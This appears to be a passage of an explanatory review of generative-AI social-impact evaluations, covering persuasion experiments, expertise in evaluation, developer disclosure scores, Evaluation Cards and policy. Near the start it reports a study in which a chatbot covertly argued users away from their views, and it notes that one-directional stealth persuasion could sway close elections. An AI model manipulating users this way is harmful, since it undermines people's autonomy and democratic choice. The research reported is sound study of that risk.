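An experiment on political persuasion shows that results can change a lot when people are studied in more ordinary conditions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. It was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity. These results alone may overstate how much chatbots would change people's politics.

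In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

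The two studies are compatible. AI persuades well when people sit through an argument, but chatbot users don't have to engage in one. Velez and colleagues therefore conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is reassuring about stealth persuasion on one economic policy, but less so about close elections. Their chatbot pushed each person away from their own view. Someone who controlled a popular chatbot could instead push all its users in the same direction, and a one-point shift can decide a close vote.

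### Whose expertise to use

Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, ask who should define these harms. They distinguish domain experts, who have professional training, from "experiential experts", who live with the thing under study or are close to someone who does. For example, engineers should decide whether an airplane's wings are strong enough, but passengers know better whether the seats are comfortable. By their count, nearly 60 domain experts developed the social impact framework, and nobody took part as an experiential expert.

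Their example comes from rural Togo, where the government used mobile phone records and machine learning to decide who would receive cash aid during the Covid-19 pandemic. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify people from the data, while villagers worried about what their spouses, families and neighbors might find out.

The researchers nearly missed this because they first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. When they then explained the data with pictures and stories, and asked how people would feel if a husband or wife saw it, the villagers had plenty to say. An evaluator can therefore consult a community and still learn little if the questions suit a specialist.

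Kahn and Kohli suggest the framework may need a new category for how AI changes relationships within families and communities. The existing privacy categories could cover part of this, but the evaluations suggested for them don't call for questions about spouses or neighbors. Kahn and Kohli leave open what to do when the two kinds of experts disagree, and who should decide.

### Should every category count equally?

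Solaiman and her co-authors conclude that all categories should receive equal importance because evaluations give only limited information about each kind of impact. This doesn't follow, since knowing little about two kinds of impact is no reason to think they are equally important.

Treating the categories as equally important would also be hard in practice. If each of the five society-level categories counted for a fifth, overreliance would count for one-fifteenth and resource gaps for one-tenth, only because the authors divided one category into three parts and the other into two. Equal weights also fit poorly with their insistence on context, since abusive imagery is a more urgent concern for an image generator than for a tool that corrects computer code. The choice of weights can also change the results, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found when they weighted the parts of ImpactBench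 differently and some models changed rank.

The recommendation makes more sense as advice not to drop a category just because there is little evidence about it. Otherwise, evaluators will keep evaluating the harms that have the most tests and neglect those that nobody has learned to measure. This is a real risk, as some later researchers who used the framework left out the society level. An evaluator could instead consider every category, decide which matter most for the system, and publish the reasons.

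## How the framework has been used, 2024 to 2026

Some of the framework's authors have since applied it themselves. After the second version appeared in June 2024, they helped organize a workshop called "Evaluating Evaluations" at that year's NeurIPS conference. The organizers wanted to include more than domain experts, and invited very short papers. The EvalEval Coalition dates its current work from this workshop. Its hosts are Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh (where Talat works) and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models. The coalition counts more than 500 people in its community.

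The coalition studies AI evaluation in general, so its work now extends well beyond the original framework. One of its main projects applies the seven system-level categories directly, while another, a public database called Evaluation Cards, hardly uses them.

### Scoring what developers publish

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used the seven categories to score published evaluations of AI models. They posted the study in November 2025 and revised it for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Both versions cover 186 first-party release reports, which are the technical papers, model cards, blog posts and other material that developers published when they released a model.

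The first version also covers 183 sources that appeared after release, and the conference version covers 248. The conference abstract describes all 248 as third-party, but according to a footnote, only 211 are entirely so. Another 17 come entirely from developers, and in the remaining 20, a developer tested its own models alongside those of other companies.

Annotators scored the level of detail in each category from 0 to 3:

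- 0 means that the source reports no evaluation.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as "We check for X".
- 2 means a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about how the evaluators obtained it.
- 3 means enough detail about the method and its limits for a reader to understand the result.

The scoring rules were looser for energy use and financial costs. A developer that reported its chips and training time got a 1, because others could use this information to make an estimate.

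The researchers also interviewed people who develop or evaluate models. The conference version lists ten: five from companies, two from nonprofits, two from universities and one from a civil-society group. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and seven were based in the United States. The interviewers showed them charts of the results before asking for explanations, so the interviews may help explain the patterns but don't independently confirm that those patterns exist.

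### Sparse and uneven reporting

In the conference version, first-party evaluations average 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The first version's averages were almost the same, at 0.72 and 2.62.

Developers reported least about the people who label data and moderate content. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mention this labor, according to the conference version. The share in the first version was 12.12%. Privacy is missing from 154 reports, environmental costs from 109 and financial costs from 100.

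Companies differ a great deal. These are some of the averages for release reports in the first version:

| Developer | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Labor | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| Google | 15 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
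| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Meta and Google have nearly the same average, but Meta's depends heavily on its environmental reporting. Without that category, Meta's average would fall to about 0.92 and Google's would rise slightly to 1.20. A buyer who cares mainly about bias would therefore learn little from the overall ranking.

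Academic developers averaged 0.77, compared with 0.56 for nonprofits, 0.55 for industry and 0.36 for government-affiliated developers. Developers of open models tended to give more detail about environmental impact and financial costs, perhaps because they are more used to publishing technical information.

### Has reporting become worse?

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting had declined, especially on bias and the environment. In the first version of their paper, the average score for environmental reporting falls from about 1.6 for models released in 2022 to about 0.2 for those released in the first three quarters of 2025.

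The evidence of a decline is weaker for bias. The average bias score fell from about 0.9 in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024, but it rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. The average across all seven categories also rose between those quarters, from 0.28 to 0.66, although the environmental score fell from 0.27 to 0.18 and labor stayed at 0. The third quarter includes only 11 models, so a few thorough reports could account for the increases.

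Industry averages also change depending on which companies release models, so comparisons within one company are more informative. Meta scored 3 for bias on its first three language models in the dataset, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but no more than 1 on the next four. Its environmental reporting scored 3 for six of the seven models, departing from the industry trend. Google's environmental score fell from 3 for GLaM in 2021 to 0 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025.

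The method may exaggerate the decline a little. Annotators used the latest available version of each document, so developers had more time to improve the documentation of older models. Some companies also publish evaluations after a model's release. Environmental information about Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large, for example, appeared about six to eighteen months later. This is useful to researchers but too late for customers who have already chosen a model.

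### Why developers leave things out

The interviewees gave practical and commercial reasons. A company employee who works on model design said bias wasn't currently a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another company employee called the environment a touchy subject and said companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad."

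Sensitive content gets more attention because companies understand that hateful text from a chatbot could damage their reputation. They find it harder to see how unequal performance would hurt them. One industry interviewee said companies usually run these evaluations only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

Some developers would struggle to report more even if they wanted to. A nonprofit that rents computing power may know how much energy it used but not where the data center is, because some providers keep the location secret for competitive reasons. Without the location, the nonprofit can't work out the emissions accurately. Other developers lack staff or don't know of a good test for a given category.

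These explanations are plausible, but they don't apply equally to every category. Developers reported on the environment in some detail a few years ago, so a lack of methods can't be the only reason they later reported less. It is harder to tell how much a lack of methods matters for labor, which they have hardly ever reported on.

### Are the two averages comparable?

The average scores of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outside evaluators are not directly comparable, because they treat missing evaluations differently. The 186 release reports produced 1,302 scores, exactly seven per report, so a developer got a 0 for every category it ignored.

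The researchers searched for third-party sources on each category, using terms such as "stereotype" and "carbon", and accepted only peer-reviewed papers from these searches. They also looked for leaderboards. A paper on bias apparently received a score for bias and no score for the other six categories. If the researchers had scored it like a release report, even a perfect bias paper would have received one 3 and six 0s, for an average of about 0.43, which is below the developers' average.

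A fairer comparison leaves out the zeros that developers received for categories they didn't report on. The conference version's figures imply that release reports average about 0.56 across all categories, but about 1.7 where the developer reported anything. Leaving out the zeros reduces the gap with third parties from about 1.9 points to 0.9. Some of the remaining gap may also come from the choice of sources, since authors are expected to explain their methods in a journal or conference paper but not in a company blog post.

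The rules for financial costs differed too. Developers got no credit for publishing the prices they charge customers, on the grounds that prices reflect business strategy rather than costs, though outsiders got credit for estimating the cost of completing a task with a model.

Reuel and colleagues ran a regression controlling for developer type, model openness and year. In the conference version, the odds of a more detailed score were roughly 9 to 100 times lower for first-party evaluations than for third-party ones in six of the seven categories. The gap remained when the researchers checked whether strict or lenient annotators could explain it. The regression can't correct for the researchers having searched for third-party evaluations by category.

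The study therefore gives good evidence that many developers leave whole categories out of their release reports, but weaker evidence that outsiders write much better evaluations than developers do when both examine the same thing.

### Detailed reports and harmful models

The scores measure how much detail a source gives, not how harmful a model is. A company could get a 3 for carefully documenting that its model is badly biased, while a company with a less biased model gets a 0 for publishing nothing. The researchers also didn't judge the quality of the evaluations, so a developer could get full marks for a detailed account of a stereotype test that doesn't predict bias in real use.

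Developers may also do much more testing than they publish. One interviewee said that OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate sensitive content intensively, yet their release reports average only 1.29 and 1.33 in that category. If the interviewee is right, the low scores partly reflect decisions about what to disclose, though customers and regulators still can't use unpublished results.

The study also shouldn't count as independent support for the framework, because Solaiman, Talat and Gohar co-wrote both. Reuel and colleagues say they chose the seven categories because the alternatives were too detailed to apply, too general, or limited to a model's behavior. This is a reasonable argument, but a team that included none of the framework's authors might have chosen a different list.

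They also disclose that some coalition members had worked on models or evaluations in the study, and say they treated every source the same way. The results show no obvious favoritism toward the coalition's hosts. Hugging Face's own models average 0.43, below the overall average for release reports.

### Leaving out the society level

The study covers none of the five society-level categories. Reuel and colleagues argue that the developer of a base model often doesn't know enough about its later uses to evaluate its effects on society. Developers control the seven system-level categories, so it is easier to hold them responsible for what they report.

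This reason makes sense for release reports, since a developer can't study a model's effect on newspaper readers before anyone has used it. It is less convincing as a reason to leave society-level effects out of the search for later sources, because researchers can study those effects after release. Some large developers also run popular chatbots, so they have information about how people use them.

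As a result, the study doesn't show who evaluates effects on jobs, trust or the concentration of power. It also leaves out joint evaluations by organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, which test models for dangerous abilities, because those evaluations fell outside the seven categories. A low score therefore doesn't mean a developer neglects safety testing in general.

### Evaluation Cards

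The coalition's other project addresses the more basic problem that readers often can't tell how an evaluator obtained a benchmark score. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that combines information about models, benchmarks and individual test results. For example, someone who reads that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH can find out which version and part of the test were used and how it was scored.

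Each card shows four things about a result:

1. Whether the evaluator disclosed the settings that others would need to repeat the test.
2. How completely the benchmark's documentation describes its purpose, scoring and limitations.
3. Whether the developer or someone else reported the result, and what risks are associated with the benchmark.
4. Whether different evaluators' scores are comparable.

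The site has a technical view for researchers and a plain-language view for people such as regulators. It doesn't grade models or developers.

In June 2026, the database covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the distinct results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. This matters because scores often differ when someone else runs the test. Among 181 groups of results from several organizations, 94 had differences above the researchers' 5% threshold.

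The database had grown to 134,652 distinct results by a later count on the EvalEval Coalition's website, and 78% of them lacked at least one setting. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean evaluators have become more open, because the collection of results had changed.

The database also allows a fairer comparison between developers and third parties than the two averages in the earlier study. Both groups had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, third parties disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers disclosed none. This supports the claim that third parties document their tests better, but they still usually leave out most of the settings. The comparison covers only what is in the database, so it could miss details developers gave in an appendix.

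Some of the results come from a shared repository, described in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), that anyone can contribute to. It stores test results, whereas the repository that Solaiman and her co-authors promised in 2023 was meant for evaluation methods. Evaluation Cards sort benchmarks into 18 categories taken from other research.

This format works well for bias tests and other benchmarks, but less well for information such as moderators' pay or a data center's emissions, which doesn't come from running a benchmark. The coalition could add thousands more results to its database and still have very little on the subjects that developers report least.

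### From research to policy

The coalition has wanted to influence governments from the start. The NeurIPS workshop's organizers hoped to develop policy recommendations for them, and the twelve people interviewed for Evaluation Cards included policy specialists. Ghosh and colleagues, in their paper on the cards, report "ongoing engagement" with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

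Engagement could mean anything from a few meetings to close cooperation, and it concerns the cards, so it doesn't show that either institute uses the social impact framework. A government that adopted the cards would get better records of benchmark results but might not ask developers about all seven kinds of impact.

Counting every policy document that discusses bias, privacy or energy use would overestimate the framework's influence. Researchers were working on all three before 2023, so a government could have covered them without reading the paper. A citation would show that officials knew of the paper, and a requirement to report on the same seven categories would be much stronger evidence of influence.

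Laws can also rely on evaluations while paying little attention to social impact. As Reuel and colleagues note, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Article 51 mainly concerns a model's capabilities, so a developer could supply the relevant results without disclosing anything about its data workers.

Reuel and colleagues want governments to require more disclosure from developers, support independent evaluators and fund shared databases. Based on their interviews, disclosure seems to matter most for labor, costs and energy, where outsiders depend on developers for information. Interviewees also wanted common standards, though one warned that companies could gain too much influence over the rules.

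A disclosure law would have to be specific to make much difference. If it only required developers to say whether they had considered their data workers' conditions, they could comply with a sentence that would score 1 on the study's scale. A requirement to publish pay rates, working hours and limits on exposure to violent material would give outsiders something they could check.
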